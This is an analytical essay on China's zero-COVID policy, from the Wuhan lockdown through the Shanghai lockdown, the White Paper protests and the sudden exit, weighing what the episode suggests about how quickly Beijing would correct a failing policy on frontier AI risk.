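# China's zero-COVID policy and its sudden end as evidence about how China would correct AI policy

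## How zero-COVID worked and how it ended

Zero-COVID was the Chinese government's policy, from 2020 to 2022, of ending every local outbreak of COVID-19 through testing, tracing, quarantine and lockdown. From 2021 officials called it "dynamic clearing", meaning that they accepted the virus would keep arriving and aimed to end each new chain of infection. In December 2022 they dropped the policy within weeks.

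People now cite the episode in arguments about artificial intelligence because it bears on whether the Chinese government would change course quickly if its policy on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) were failing, which nobody can test directly. Changing course here means noticing that a policy is failing and replacing it with a better one, and a government can do this fast but still late or unprepared. Some people take the end of zero-COVID as a sign that Beijing can reverse a policy in days, while others see a leadership that waited too long and then changed course abruptly. Both readings rest on the same events, which began with a sharp turn towards control.

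### January 2020: the turn to lockdown

Doctors in Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, saw the danger in the last days of December 2019. On 27 December Zhang Jixian, a respiratory specialist, reported pneumonia in three members of one family and reasoned that only an infectious disease would make all three ill at once. On 30 December the city's health commission asked hospitals for their cases and demanded secrecy, according to Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), a timeline drawn from Dali Yang's book on the outbreak. Hospitals had already filed reports with local disease-control centres, but Gao Fu, the head of the national centre, learned of the outbreak from social media late that evening.

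On 1 January the police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers" for talking about the outbreak, and state television broadcast the news nationwide the next day. On 3 January they made Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates in a private chat group, sign a letter of reprimand. He caught the virus and died on 7 February. Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor ‘Inappropriate,’ Investigator Says* (2020) reports that China's top disciplinary body later criticised the local police for their handling of his case.

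Meanwhile the official case count stopped rising. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), Wuhan's health commission published no updates during a political meeting in the city from 6 to 10 January. It then cut its cumulative total from 59 cases to 41, and reported no new infections during a second meeting from 12 to 17 January.

National authorities, as well as local officials, restricted information about the outbreak. On 1 January, the National Health Commission in Beijing told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release any data on it. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, raised the outbreak on 7 January at the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body, but nobody has published what he asked for. On 15 January, the national commission sent provincial health authorities 63 pages of confidential instructions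 and told them to act within five hours, while Wuhan's health commission was telling the public that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear who had decided to withhold information. Wuhan's mayor said on national television that the law had kept him from sharing it without permission from above.

The government changed course on 20 January, when Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his part in the SARS epidemic of 2003, confirmed on state television that the virus passed between people, and Xi instructed officials to make controlling it a priority. Two days later Xi approved the closure of Wuhan and the rest of Hubei. At about 2:30 a.m. on 23 January Wuhan's leaders announced that they would seal the city at 10 a.m., and about 500,000 people left before then. The government then sent 344 medical teams, with more than 44,000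 health workers, to Hubei. In February the party removed its secretaries in Hubei and Wuhan, along with the two heads of the provincial health commission.

### How the controls worked

The system that grew out of Wuhan followed a fixed sequence, which *Assessing the mechanism of citywide test-trace-isolate Zero-COVID policy and exit strategy* (Yuan, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes and models. After one confirmed infection, the entire city was tested, including people without symptoms. To save time, laboratories mixed swabs from several people in one tube and retested only if the mixture was positive. In later rounds, they tested residents of high-risk districts individually and kept pooling swabs elsewhere. A round usually took two or three days, and the city repeated them until it found no new infections.

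A positive test result turned a person's health code red. The code appeared on a phone as green, yellow or red and drew on location data, travel history and links to possible carriers. People needed a green code to travel or enter most public places. Zhejiang province introduced the system first, and the government extended it nationwide in February 2020. Tracers assigned red or yellow codes to the infected person's contacts. Infected people and their close contacts had to go to designated facilities. Close contacts generally stayed there for two weeks and then spent another week at home, but by the autumn of 2022 the requirement was seven days in a facility and three at home.

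Tracers also pursued the contacts of contacts. Yuan and colleagues model a case with *c* close contacts as having *c* × (*c* − 1) secondary contacts, assuming that none overlap, so each case sends *c*² people into isolation. Doubling the number of close contacts from 10 to 20 therefore raises the number of people isolated from 100 to 400.

Local governments carried out zero-COVID, and their superiors judged them by case counts. Officials who let an outbreak grow could lose their posts, as the leaders of Hubei had, so they had good reason to lock down more people, and for longer, than national rules required. Beijing complained about these excessive lockdowns but also depended on them. When Shanghai's government told neighbourhood committees in mid-2022 to stop adding their own restrictions, the committees answered that the orders had come from above, by telephone and never in writing.

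For two years the method did what the government wanted. *Threshold conditions for curbing COVID-19 with a dynamic zero-case policy* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counted 101 outbreaks in mainland China up to 31 May 2022, excluding the smallest, and the authorities ended all 101. Outside Wuhan and Shanghai, these outbreaks caused few or no reported deaths. Delta outbreaks, which began in May 2021, lasted 23 days on average.

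An outbreak shrinks once each infected person passes the virus to fewer than one other on average. If each would infect *R* others without controls, the controls have to cut transmission by more than (*R* − 1)/*R*, which is more than half when *R* is 2 and more than two-thirds when it is 3. Much of that reduction came from early detection, since a city that starts with a handful of cases can trace nearly all of their contacts. Omicron, the variant that spread in China from early 2022, raised *R* and often caused no symptoms, so cases had multiplied before anyone found them. Tang and colleagues estimated *R* at about 3 to 3.3 in the first phase of Shanghai's outbreak, so controls had to block about 66 to 70 percent of transmission just to stop the growth.

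Omicron outbreaks took 45 days to clear on average, twice as long as Delta's. They were also much more frequent. Of the 101 outbreaks, 43 began after 8 January 2022, in less than five months. In March the authorities told cities to finish each round of testing within 24 hours. Yuan and colleagues estimated that the north-eastern province of Jilin could still get an Omicron outbreak down to zero in about 50 days if it had enough staff and tests and people complied. Elimination was still possible, but it took much more effort and left much less room for error.

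### Shanghai, spring 2022

Shanghai, a city of 25 million, was known for handling outbreaks with lighter restrictions. From 16 to 27 March 2022, it tried to contain Omicron by closing individual districts and testing repeatedly. On 26 March, Wu Fan, a senior figure at the city's leading medical college, said that Shanghai would not lock down because it was too important to the national economy. Police had just opened an investigation into two people who had posted that a closure was coming.

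The closure began on 28 March in Pudong, the eastern part of the city, and covered all of Shanghai from 1 April. *Estimation of disease burden and clinical severity of COVID-19* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason for such a severe closure: in mid-April only 62 percent of residents over 60 had completed a first course of vaccination, and only 38 percent had received a booster. Daily infections peaked at 27,719 on 13 April, according to official figures reported in *Shanghai embarks on road to recovery following lockdown* (Zhou, Cao and Ma, 2022). The city government lifted the lockdown on 1 June.

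During Shanghai's lockdown, residents who could not leave their homes struggled to get food. Axios' *A modern city starves* (2022) described bare shelves, overstretched delivery services and unreliable government parcels. Medical care also failed, beginning before the lockdown. On 23 March a nurse, Zhou Shengni, died of an asthma attack after the hospital where she worked refused to let her in. Caixin's *Shanghai Nurse’s Death Triggers Frustrations Over Covid Curbs* (2022) drew wide attention to her case. Human Rights Watch (2022) gathered accounts of hospitals that had closed or sent their staff to carry out tests, and of officials who turned patients away because they had no negative test result. The city eventually ordered every hospital to reopen its emergency ward, according to South China Morning Post's *Shanghai tells city hospitals to reopen emergency wards after Covid-19 lockdowns*.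 Nikkei Asia, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Inside Shanghai’s Covid Lockdown Nightmare* (2022), reported that 200 or more people were believed to have died for lack of hospital access.

Officials also separated children who tested positive from their parents. One quarantine site, a 50,000-bed section of an exhibition centre, took in 174,308 people during the outbreak, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Weary and relieved* (2022). Residents banged pots and pans at their windows in protest.

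By 1 June Shanghai had reported 626,811 infections and 588 deaths. The death count may be too low. The city announced its first deaths of the outbreak only in mid-April, long after infections had passed 100,000, and Fortune (2022) noted reports of deaths in infected care homes that the authorities had not attributed to COVID-19. Chen and colleagues used the city's own numbers, so their estimate of 2.4 deaths per 100,000 residents may also be too low. Hong Kong, where the same variant spread under looser controls, recorded 124 per 100,000. Even if Shanghai had counted only one death in ten, its rate would have been about a fifth of Hong Kong's.

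### October 2022 to January 2023

On 13 October 2022, just before the party congress that gave Xi a third term as general secretary, a man hung two banners attacking lockdowns and calling for democracy on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. Police quickly took them down and censors removed mentions of them online, but news of the protest spread, and protesters repeated his slogans six weeks later.

The next trouble came in late October, when the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn stopped workers from leaving its huge plant in Zhengzhou, hoping to prevent infection while maintaining production. Some climbed the barriers and walked home. Foxconn hired replacements, and on the night of 22 November workers fought with police over unpaid bonuses and having to live with colleagues who had tested positive. The company offered 10,000 yuan, about 1,400 dollars, to anyone who would quit and leave.

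By then the government had begun to loosen the rules. Xi chaired the meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee on 10 November that discussed a package of changes, according to Xinhua's *Standing Committee of Political Bureau of CPC Central Committee discusses optimizing COVID-19* (2022), and the health authorities published it the next day. These were the Twenty Measures. An English text appears in Zhang and Wu's *Scientific and targeted prevention and control measures to optimize COVID‐19 response* (2023). The main changes were these:

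- Close contacts would spend five days in central quarantine and three at home, and tracers would stop looking for contacts of contacts.
- Lockdowns would normally cover a building or part of one, and cities would no longer test everyone except where they could not explain how the virus was spreading.
- Local governments could not close schools, businesses or roads without authority, and those that caused serious harm by doing so would face punishment.
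- Hospitals would add beds and intensive-care capacity, and health authorities would stockpile medicines and speed up booster shots for the elderly.

Officials denied that the changes were an exit from zero-COVID. In the notice, translated in Pekingnology's *Full Text & Analysis* (2022), they promised to hold "unswervingly" to dynamic zero-COVID and warned twice against reading the changes as a relaxation. They told local governments to avoid excessive lockdowns, but also not to "wait and see" when cases appeared. Cities interpreted this differently: Shijiazhuang, near Beijing, lifted most restrictions for a time, while others kept theirs. On 15 November, residents of a locked-down district of Guangzhou broke through the barriers and marched. China Daily reported that on 22 November, with nearly 29,000 new infections in a day, a national disease-control official was still calling for "more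 resolute and decisive measures".

On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, killed ten people. The region had been under lockdown for more than three months, and many people believed the barriers around the building had kept firefighters from reaching it in time. Crowds gathered outside the city government on 25 November, and a senior official promised to end the lockdown in low-risk areas. On 26 November, a student in Nanjing stood on the steps of her university holding a blank sheet of paper as a comment on censorship, until someone snatched it from her. Hundreds of students then held up blank sheets of their own.

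The demonstrations became known as the White Paper protests, after the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up. They spread to Shanghai, Chengdu, Xi'an and other cities, mostly as vigils for the dead, but in Shanghai some of the crowd called on Xi and the Communist Party to step down. Police let many gatherings go ahead, but in Shanghai they surrounded the crowd in the early morning, used pepper spray and arrested several people. The next day they tackled bystanders near the site. Censors deleted images of the protests.

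On 7 December, thirteen days after the fire, the government issued the Ten Measures, which in effect ended zero-COVID. People with mild or symptomless infections could now stay at home, according to China Daily's *China optimizes COVID-19 policies* (2022). People no longer needed a health code or negative test to travel between regions or enter most public places, though care homes, hospitals and schools were among the exceptions. The government also banned blocking fire exits or apartment doors for disease control. It called for faster vaccination of people over 60, especially those over 80, at the same time as it removed most of the restrictions that had protected them from the virus. Close contacts officially still had to quarantine at home for five days, according to Shenzhen Daily's *COVID response optimized with 10 new measures* (2022).

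Official descriptions of the policy changed more slowly than the rules. China Daily reported that on the day of the announcement Liang Wannian, a member of the health commission's expert panel, told reporters that the measures were not a complete relaxation. Officials later emphasised that the virus had become weaker. Wu Zunyou, the chief epidemiologist of the national disease-control centre, pointed out that the share of severe cases had dropped from 16.47 percent in 2020 to 0.18 percent in 2022, a comparison that *Response to global public health emergency* repeats in its defence of the three years of containment. *Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19*, a review of Chinese practice, dates the end of the dynamic zero-COVID period to 10 November 2022 and calls what followed a "transitional period", although officials spent the first weeks of that period insisting that the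 policy was still in force.

On 8 January 2023 the government stopped managing COVID-19 under the rules for its most dangerous class of infectious disease. It no longer isolated infected people, traced their contacts or marked out risk zones, and it reopened the border by ending quarantine for travellers from abroad. By then Omicron had been spreading through Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing and Chengdu for weeks, and hospitals were struggling with sick and dying patients.

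## The argument that China can reverse a failing policy quickly

The optimistic reading of the episode is that China's leaders could drop a failing policy on AI risk as fast as they dropped zero-COVID. They had staked their prestige on zero-COVID, yet they dropped it 26 days after first easing it, and no court, legislature or election could have delayed them.

### Prestige, speed and the absence of a veto

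The party seldom discloses what its Politburo Standing Committee discusses at its weekly meetings. The political scientist Minxin Pei (2023) found in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* that the party published summaries of only three of these meetings in 2022, and that Xi defended zero-COVID at all three. In May, midway through Shanghai's lockdown, Xi told the committee that the party's nature and principles determined its COVID policy, so an official who doubted lockdowns was in effect doubting the party. He also called for a struggle against anyone who questioned the policy. In Wuhan in June, he described the measures as "correct and effective", according to The New World. Carnegie Endowment (2022) wrote, as the policy was collapsing, that Xi wanted to be able to say the party's system had managed the virus better than any Western democracy.

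Few people expected Xi to give up zero-COVID so soon. Three days after the Twenty Measures, TIME published Gunia's *Despite Some Easing, Zero-Covid Is Here To Stay, Experts Say* (2022). Ruwitch (2022) recalled in *China pivots quickly on its COVID messaging* that Liang Wannian, an architect of the policy, had cited Omicron's excess deaths in defending it only two months before he presented the Ten Measures. The first public sign of the exit was a 160-word Xinhua report, published late on 30 November, about a meeting between Vice Premier Sun Chunlan and the health commission. According to Frontline, local officials were racing to lock down millions of people until that evening.

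Nobody has announced when Xi decided to end zero-COVID. Pei places the decision on Sunday 27 November, at an emergency meeting of the Standing Committee that the party never made public. That morning People's Daily, the party's newspaper, promised in a front-page commentary to maintain zero-COVID. The next day it left the term out of a commentary under the same pen name, which it reserves for the leadership's most authoritative messages. Also on 28 November, the new head of domestic security called his officials together to carry out the leadership's recent decisions. On 2 December, party officials in a district of Hangzhou studied the "spirit" of a Standing Committee meeting. The only such meeting the party had announced that autumn was on 10 November and had reaffirmed zero-COVID, which suggests that the officials were studying an unannounced one. This evidence is circumstantial but consistent.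 If Pei is right, the Ten Measures came ten days after the decision.

The easiest step to defend is that nobody could veto the change. The national legislature was not due to meet until March 2023, and nobody needed its vote. Writing about the U-turn in early 2023, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that autocratic leaders find it politically hard to correct course, but that the state can pivot quickly if the leader does change his mind. The economist Qian Liu (2022) called China's ability to execute major policies "always impressive" and counted the end of zero-COVID as an example. Drezner was more guarded. He warned that Xi could turn back just as fast, and quoted an Asia Society report that described that winter's changes as tactical. His principle also covers only what happens after the leader changes his mind, and the count of 26 days likewise begins only when the leadership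 had started to move.

### Who applies this to AI

Almost nobody has extended the argument from COVID to AI in print. Liu was writing about economic growth, and Drezner about foreign policy. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, whom Drezner quotes, came a little closer when he wrote that Xi had reversed "major covid-19, economic and technology policies", but he was writing about Xi's tactical agility and made no claim about AI risk.

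The closest match to this argument is a comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In April 2023 a user called Lao Mein posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, which dismissed a new Chinese guideline on AI as a public-relations statement and told Western readers not to expect Beijing to join a treaty limiting AI. A Westerner who had done business in China replied with two reasons for hope. He thought that many senior Chinese leaders trained as engineers and engage readily with technical arguments about safety, and that they can make rapid changes in "technology adoption, regulation, and economic markets" once they have decided on something. As an example, he said that he had paid his rent with shoeboxes full of 100-yuan notes under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, and that the country then went nearly cashless "almost overnight".

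The comment's example, mobile payment, is weak support for its claim that China can reverse a failing policy quickly. Mobile payment was a convenient new product that people wanted to use. Adopting it did not require a leader to abandon a policy he had staked his reputation on, or anyone to concede that a policy had failed. Zero-COVID, which the comment does not mention, would have been a much better example because ending it required both.

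Outright reversals are also rare in China's AI policy. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used a trained classifier to compare pairs of official directives up to 2024, and counted 18 reversals, 86 restrictions and 1,147 expansions under Xi.

### Krugman's column

The reversal contradicted a common claim about autocracy. Paul Krugman's New York Times column of 28 November 2022, "How China Lost the Covid War", which the Deccan Herald reprinted, argued that autocrats can make huge mistakes because nobody can tell them when they are wrong. The column compared "Xi's refusal to back off zero Covid" with Vladimir Putin's disaster in Ukraine, though Krugman admitted that he was no China expert and had no idea where things were going. Xi's government backed off nine days later, and by Pei's dating Xi had decided to do so the day before the column appeared.

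By late December Krugman had written a second column, *Policy paralysis*, in which he acknowledged that Xi had "abruptly ended" the policy. He now criticised Xi for refusing to prepare, above all for failing to adopt the most effective vaccines and get them to old people. He had to give up his claim that Xi would not change course, but the new criticism was consistent with his first column, where he had already complained that China had no Plan B.

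Krugman had expected Xi to hold on because ending the policy would mean tacitly admitting error, which, he wrote, autocrats never find easy. But Xi ended it without admitting anything. Pei describes how the phrase "dynamic zero-COVID" vanished from official announcements, while Xi met foreign visitors and left the news to others. In February 2023 the Standing Committee declared the exit a miracle in the history of human civilisation. Leaders who control the press can change a policy and largely avoid the admission of error that Krugman had in mind. This supports the optimistic reading, because it suggests that prestige may be a smaller obstacle in China than outsiders assume.

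### What caused the reversal

However, the speed of a reversal is a poor measure of a government's responsiveness. A government may drop a policy quickly because it has listened to complaints or because the policy has already collapsed, and the announcement would look much the same either way. Which of these happened with zero-COVID depends on why China's leaders acted in November 2022.

Many people credit the protests with ending zero-COVID. The consultancy RANE (2023) made the boldest version of this argument, claiming that Xi chose to capitulate because a violent crackdown would have damaged the party's legitimacy too much and invited Western sanctions. It considered the death of Jiang Zemin, a former leader, the most likely reason that the exit was sudden rather than spread over months, since mourning for him could have revived and broadened the protests. But Jiang died on 30 November,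 the same day as Sun's announcement and three days after the meeting that Pei infers, so his death may have sped up the change but probably did not start it.

The first easing came two weeks before the White Paper protests, so they cannot explain it either. Earlier unrest, such as that at Foxconn's plant, had not challenged the central government in many cities at once.

The protests do explain the second step fairly well. On 22 November the government's pandemic task force publicly vowed that zero-COVID would not change, and eight days later Sun was signalling its end. The protests were the new development in that week, since the economy had not suddenly worsened and infections had already been climbing for a month. Pei concludes that the protests turned a gradual exit into a "big bang", but doubts that they threatened the party's rule, because turnout was probably modest and the police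 could have crushed them. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party journal, also thought that the protests sped up the decision, according to the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*.

The protests may have been useful to officials as well as alarming. Huang, in *Did China's Street Protests End Harsh COVID Policies?*, reports two conjectures about how. Taisu Zhang, a law professor at Yale, suggested that they gave the leadership a "political off-ramp", because the government would be blamed less for the coming deaths if the public had demanded the change. Yan Long, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that local governments used them to bargain with Beijing. The leadership had done little to prepare for the change, which is hard to reconcile with speculation in The Diplomat (2023) that it had been waiting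 for an opportune moment to make it.

The best evidence that zero-COVID was failing before anyone relaxed it comes from epidemiologists. In *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from 'zero-COVID'*, Goldberg, Lin and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to official case counts up to 11 November and to an online survey of 26 December, in which people reported whether they had been ill. They treated the case counts as reliable because testing was frequent and compulsory in that period. From 28 October to 11 November, with the full controls in force, infections doubled about every 4.7 days. The controls were blocking about 56 percent of transmission, with a plausible range of 46 to 64 percent. Without controls, each infected person would have infected about 3.1 others, so the controls needed to block about 68 percent of transmission to stop infections from growing, which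 is above even the top of that range.

Goldberg and colleagues estimate that by 7 December about a million people were catching the virus every day. This figure is less certain because compulsory testing had lapsed after the Twenty Measures. They had no usable data for the four weeks in between, so they assumed that the virus spread at least as fast as before. In a separate model of Beijing by Leung and colleagues, growth was fastest in mid-November, when many restrictions still applied. The two models disagree about the timing of the wave, but in both the virus was spreading fast before the Ten Measures.

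The early counts may also be unreliable. Pei notes that reported infections fell around the party congress in October and began to climb a week after it closed. Local officials may have tightened controls for the congress and then relaxed them, or the health commission may have held back the true numbers. If it held them back, some of the growth that Goldberg and colleagues measured was due to delayed reporting. But infections that double every 4.7 days increase about eightfold in two weeks, which is a lot of growth to attribute to reporting delays.

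Pei gives the economy at least as much weight as the virus. Growth was 4.8 percent in the first quarter of 2022 and close to zero in the second, and a monthly survey of manufacturers pointed to contraction from August onwards. Local governments, which paid for most of the testing and quarantine, were short of money. In the first eight months of the year they took in 7.4 trillion yuan and spent 14.4 trillion. Income from the funds that include land sales fell by nearly 27 percent. In 21 provinces, revenue had been growing before March but shrank afterwards. Huang reports that Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, wrote to the leadership to warn that the government's controls were hurting China's place in global supply chains.

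Not all of this strain came from zero-COVID. Local governments spend more than they collect even in ordinary years, and a housing slump caused much of the fall in land sales. Based on the unusual rise in health spending, Pei estimates that the policy directly cost 229 billion yuan (about $33 billion) in 2022, less than 1 percent of all public spending that year. The lockdowns surely cost much more in lost output and taxes, but Pei does not estimate that amount, so his description of the burden as "unbearable" is a judgement about what the leaders would tolerate.

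China's leaders had tolerated the economic strain for months. At the end of July, after the economy's worst quarter, the Politburo said that officials should weigh the costs of zero-COVID in political terms. Economic strain can explain why Xi wanted to end the policy but not why he waited until the winter. Pei attributes the delay to the party congress. Until it closed on 22 October, the leadership's priority was to avoid any loss of control that might spoil it, and afterwards Xi had much less reason to keep the policy.

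The most plausible account combines these causes. Omicron made zero-COVID less effective, and also more expensive because every extra outbreak meant another lockdown. The end of the congress freed Xi to loosen the policy, which he did gradually until the protests persuaded him to move faster.

### A government that listens, or one that had lost control

How strongly this supports the optimistic reading depends on which cause was decisive. If it was the protests, then the government does respond to complaints, at least when people in many cities make them publicly and at the same time. It had ignored quieter warnings, including those from its own medical experts, who had urged it to prepare for an exit. The protesters had also experienced the policy's harm directly. If the public could not see that an AI policy was failing, people would not protest against it until late.

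If the virus forced the change, then in issuing the Ten Measures the government was mostly accepting that containment had already failed. It could still have tried to close every affected city as it had closed Shanghai, but each week of spread made that option worse. The speed of the December reversal would then reflect how fast Omicron cases doubled more than how well the leadership makes decisions. One could expect a similar retreat from an AI policy only after the policy had visibly broken down, and only if the breakdown left the government with an alternative.

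The economic explanation reflects better on the leadership, because it implies that Xi weighed the policy's harms against its benefits and accepted a humiliating conclusion. Pei sees real pragmatism in this, and it is probably the optimists' best evidence. But ending zero-COVID was expected to restore growth. If a failing AI policy let developers move too fast, correcting it would mean giving up some growth, so the motive that helped end the lockdowns would be a reason to keep the policy.

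## The argument that correction comes late and swings too far

On the pessimistic reading, Beijing can reverse a policy within days, but it does so late, after much damage, and then goes too far. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, gives the fullest version of this argument. Her book *High Wire* (2024) is mainly about how China regulates its technology companies, but she applies the same argument to zero-COVID.

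### Officials who look upwards

Zhang calls her account the dynamic pyramid model. The party's leaders are at the top, followed by regulators, companies and the public. She describes the system as hierarchical in structure, volatile in process and fragile in outcome. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*, she explained how the hierarchy produces the volatility and fragility.

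Officials' careers depend on their superiors, so they watch for signs of what the leaders want. While the leaders favour an industry, or have not made their wishes clear, intervening is risky, so most officials do very little and problems build up. Once the leaders signal that they want action, the risk is in seeming half-hearted, so officials do too much. Reports of the harm this causes have to pass up through the same hierarchy, where they get lost or distorted. Zhang calls the resulting delay an information lag. The leaders understand what has gone wrong only once the side effects are severe, and then they reverse course sharply.

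Zhang told Hendrix that a centralised regime can act very quickly if it gets timely and accurate feedback. In an earlier article, *Agility Over Stability* (2023), she described the top leaders as "adaptable" and wrote that the public has to "yelp" to be heard. She therefore disagrees with the optimists mostly about what happens before the leaders decide.

She sees the same pattern in China's COVID policy, which went from lax to severe and then ended "overnight". January 2020 fits the pattern fairly well, since officials in Wuhan hid cases for weeks and then sealed the city within hours. The local governments that locked down more people than national rules required also fit it.

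The model also helps explain why a gradual exit failed. An insider in the health system told The Diplomat that Beijing had meant to loosen zero-COVID step by step after the party congress. But local officials still answered for case numbers, so they hesitated to ease restrictions. TIME argued that the central government therefore had to take bolder steps, such as dismantling the national tracking system, to make them act. Chatham House's *China's zero-COVID cannot continue, reopening is needed* (2022) likewise described lower-level officials who avoided decisions, waited for instructions and fell back on what had worked in 2020 and 2021. The Diplomat added that once a central signal is clear enough, local governments may take it to mean that the whole campaign is over. If so, officials who respond too little to small steps will respond too much to large ones.

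The information lag is harder to find in 2022, when testing was compulsory and the government published case counts every day. According to Pei, Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee in March that "perseverance is victory" and called on the party to overcome battle fatigue, so he evidently knew that people were tired of the policy. If Pei is right that the leadership was holding on until the party congress, it knew the bad news but gave it less weight than a smooth congress.

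Pei argues that the hierarchy also made it risky for local officials to prepare for an exit, because stocking fever medicine, adding hospital beds or pressing old people to get vaccinated might have looked like doubt about zero-COVID. Officials needed permission to plan for the policy's failure, and only the leaders could give it, so better reporting to Beijing would not have solved this problem.

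### The technology crackdown

Zhang developed her model from the government's campaign against Chinese technology companies between late 2020 and early 2022. The government had largely left them alone for about a decade before that, during which Alibaba, an online retailer, and Tencent, a messaging and games company, came to dominate the market. According to Yan's review of *High Wire* (2025), Zhang's reasons for the inaction include rivalry between agencies, corruption, and later an anti-corruption drive that made officials afraid to act.

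The government changed course over Ant Group, a payments and lending company that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had spun off. Ant called itself a technology company, which brought it a much higher valuation and lighter rules than a bank. Investors were about to value it at about $320 billion in its stock market listing, more than JPMorgan. Financial regulators feared a bubble, and Ma criticised them in a public speech. The regulators took the matter to the top leadership, and the government halted the listing two days before trading was due to start.

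Other agencies then hurried to show their loyalty. On Christmas Eve 2020 the competition regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between Alibaba and its rivals. Alibaba's shares fell more than 13 percent on the next trading day, which wiped out over $100 billion in market value. Four months later the regulator fined the company $2.8 billion, the largest antitrust fine in Chinese history, and the shares rose 7 percent because investors had feared worse. In Cognitive Revolution's *China's Tech Tightrope*, Zhang describes a similar action against the ride-hailing company Didi. It listed in New York against the wishes of the internet regulator, which opened a security review two days later.

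The government signalled an easing in early 2022, about 18 months after it had stopped Ant's listing. By then Alibaba had lost more than three-quarters of its market value. Zhang believes that the regulators' concerns were genuine but that their methods drove away investors and widened the gap with American companies. The campaign left the market about as concentrated as before, according to Yan, though it pushed money towards more advanced technology.

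The crackdown is good evidence that officials overshoot, because several agencies joined in once the leaders' signal changed. It is weaker evidence of an information lag. The fall in Alibaba's share price was visible within a day, yet the campaign went on for more than a year, so the leaders may have known about the damage and accepted it, as they did with zero-COVID.

Zhang's cases are also the ones in which policy swung most visibly. Besides COVID and the crackdown, they include private tutoring, the property market and the one-child policy. They therefore cannot show how often Beijing adjusts a policy quietly and in time. In a review in Pacific Affairs, Yukyung Yeo points out that the book's own evidence shows that much of the regulation is decentralised in practice, with local governments and the companies themselves sharing the work. Such a system has more places where someone might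 notice a mistake than a strict hierarchy would.

### Threshold whiplash

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of prediction. They study governments that use AI to find dissidents. Any such system gives people a risk score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the police act. Lowering that threshold misses fewer real opponents but sweeps in more innocent people.

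Because real opponents are rare, even an accurate system mostly flags harmless people. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It catches nine or ten of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Even if the system wrongly flagged just 0.1 percent of harmless people, it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms.

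Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this arithmetic leads to policy swings because of the incentives of the officials who run the system. Beijing judges local officials on stability, so they would rather flag too many people than too few. Grievances accumulate until the public reacts, and Beijing then steps in, loosens the controls abruptly and uses propaganda to repair the damage. Controls tighten again at the next sensitive moment. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash", and their main example is the end of zero-COVID. They do not expect better AI to stop it, because opponents will remain rare, people will learn to avoid whatever the system flags, and officials will keep adjusting the data to please their superiors.

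Health codes fit this theory only in part. They did catch many people who were not infected. Under the contact-tracing rules described earlier, officials isolated 400 people for a case with 20 close contacts. If the infected person passed the virus to three others and each of those infected three more, only 12 of the 400 would have had it. Officials could also adjust something like a threshold, which was how distant a contact had to be to avoid isolation. The Twenty Measures moved this threshold by ending the tracing of contacts of contacts.

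But a health code mostly applied a rule about exposure and did not predict people's behaviour. People given a red code for being near a case had usually been near one, so the code had applied the rule correctly, even though the rule was broad. Unlike dissidents, a virus also does not change its behaviour to escape a classifier. Anastasopoulos and Lian's clearest example of abuse comes from Henan province in 2022, where officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. This was deliberate, so even a perfectly accurate system would not have prevented it.

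The exit does not match the theory closely either. The protesters of November 2022 were angry mainly about lockdowns and the deaths in Ürümqi, and Omicron was spreading too fast for the controls to contain, whether or not the codes were accurate. The government also did not bring the COVID controls back, so there was one large swing and no cycle. The argument fits best in describing local officials who enforce too much until Beijing suddenly relents, but Zhang's model explains this without any prediction system. The article is also about AI as a tool of repression and makes no claim about how Beijing would correct a policy on the risks of AI.

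### Feedback, memory and promotion

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), an essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that democratic leaders learn from votes and a free press when a policy is failing, while autocrats have to rely on cruder measures. A machine learning system trained on censored speech and police records will tend to confirm what an autocrat already believes, even though it seems to offer a substitute for votes and a free press. Nobody outside the government can safely point this out.

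Farrell and colleagues do use zero-COVID as an example, though they wrote before it ended. They describe a policy that succeeded on one crude measure, infections, while people went hungry and the economy suffered. Within about three months of publication the government gave up that measure, so its statistics did not permanently prevent it from changing the policy. The essay also includes a counterexample to its argument. Local officials had moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the poverty figures, and Xi later acknowledged the problem and questioned uniform numerical targets.

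Drexel and Kelley (2023) argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China because the party suppresses the memory of disasters, so the public cannot demand change and the government does not have to learn. They call this "disaster amnesia". Their best example is SARS, which the government covered up for about four months in 2002 and 2003. It then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent a repeat, yet officials still hid the early spread of COVID-19. In Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley adds that China treats whistleblowers so badly, and they achieve so little, that few people will take the risk.

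Drexel and Kelley wrote almost six months after zero-COVID ended but drew only on the Wuhan cover-up, not on the lockdowns or the exit. Their evidence is therefore much more relevant to whether China would detect an AI accident early than to whether it would abandon a failing policy. Suppressed memory cannot explain why China was slow to end zero-COVID in 2022, because hundreds of millions of people were living under the controls at the time. It may matter more in the next crisis, since the authorities have detained protesters and discouraged public discussion of the protests.

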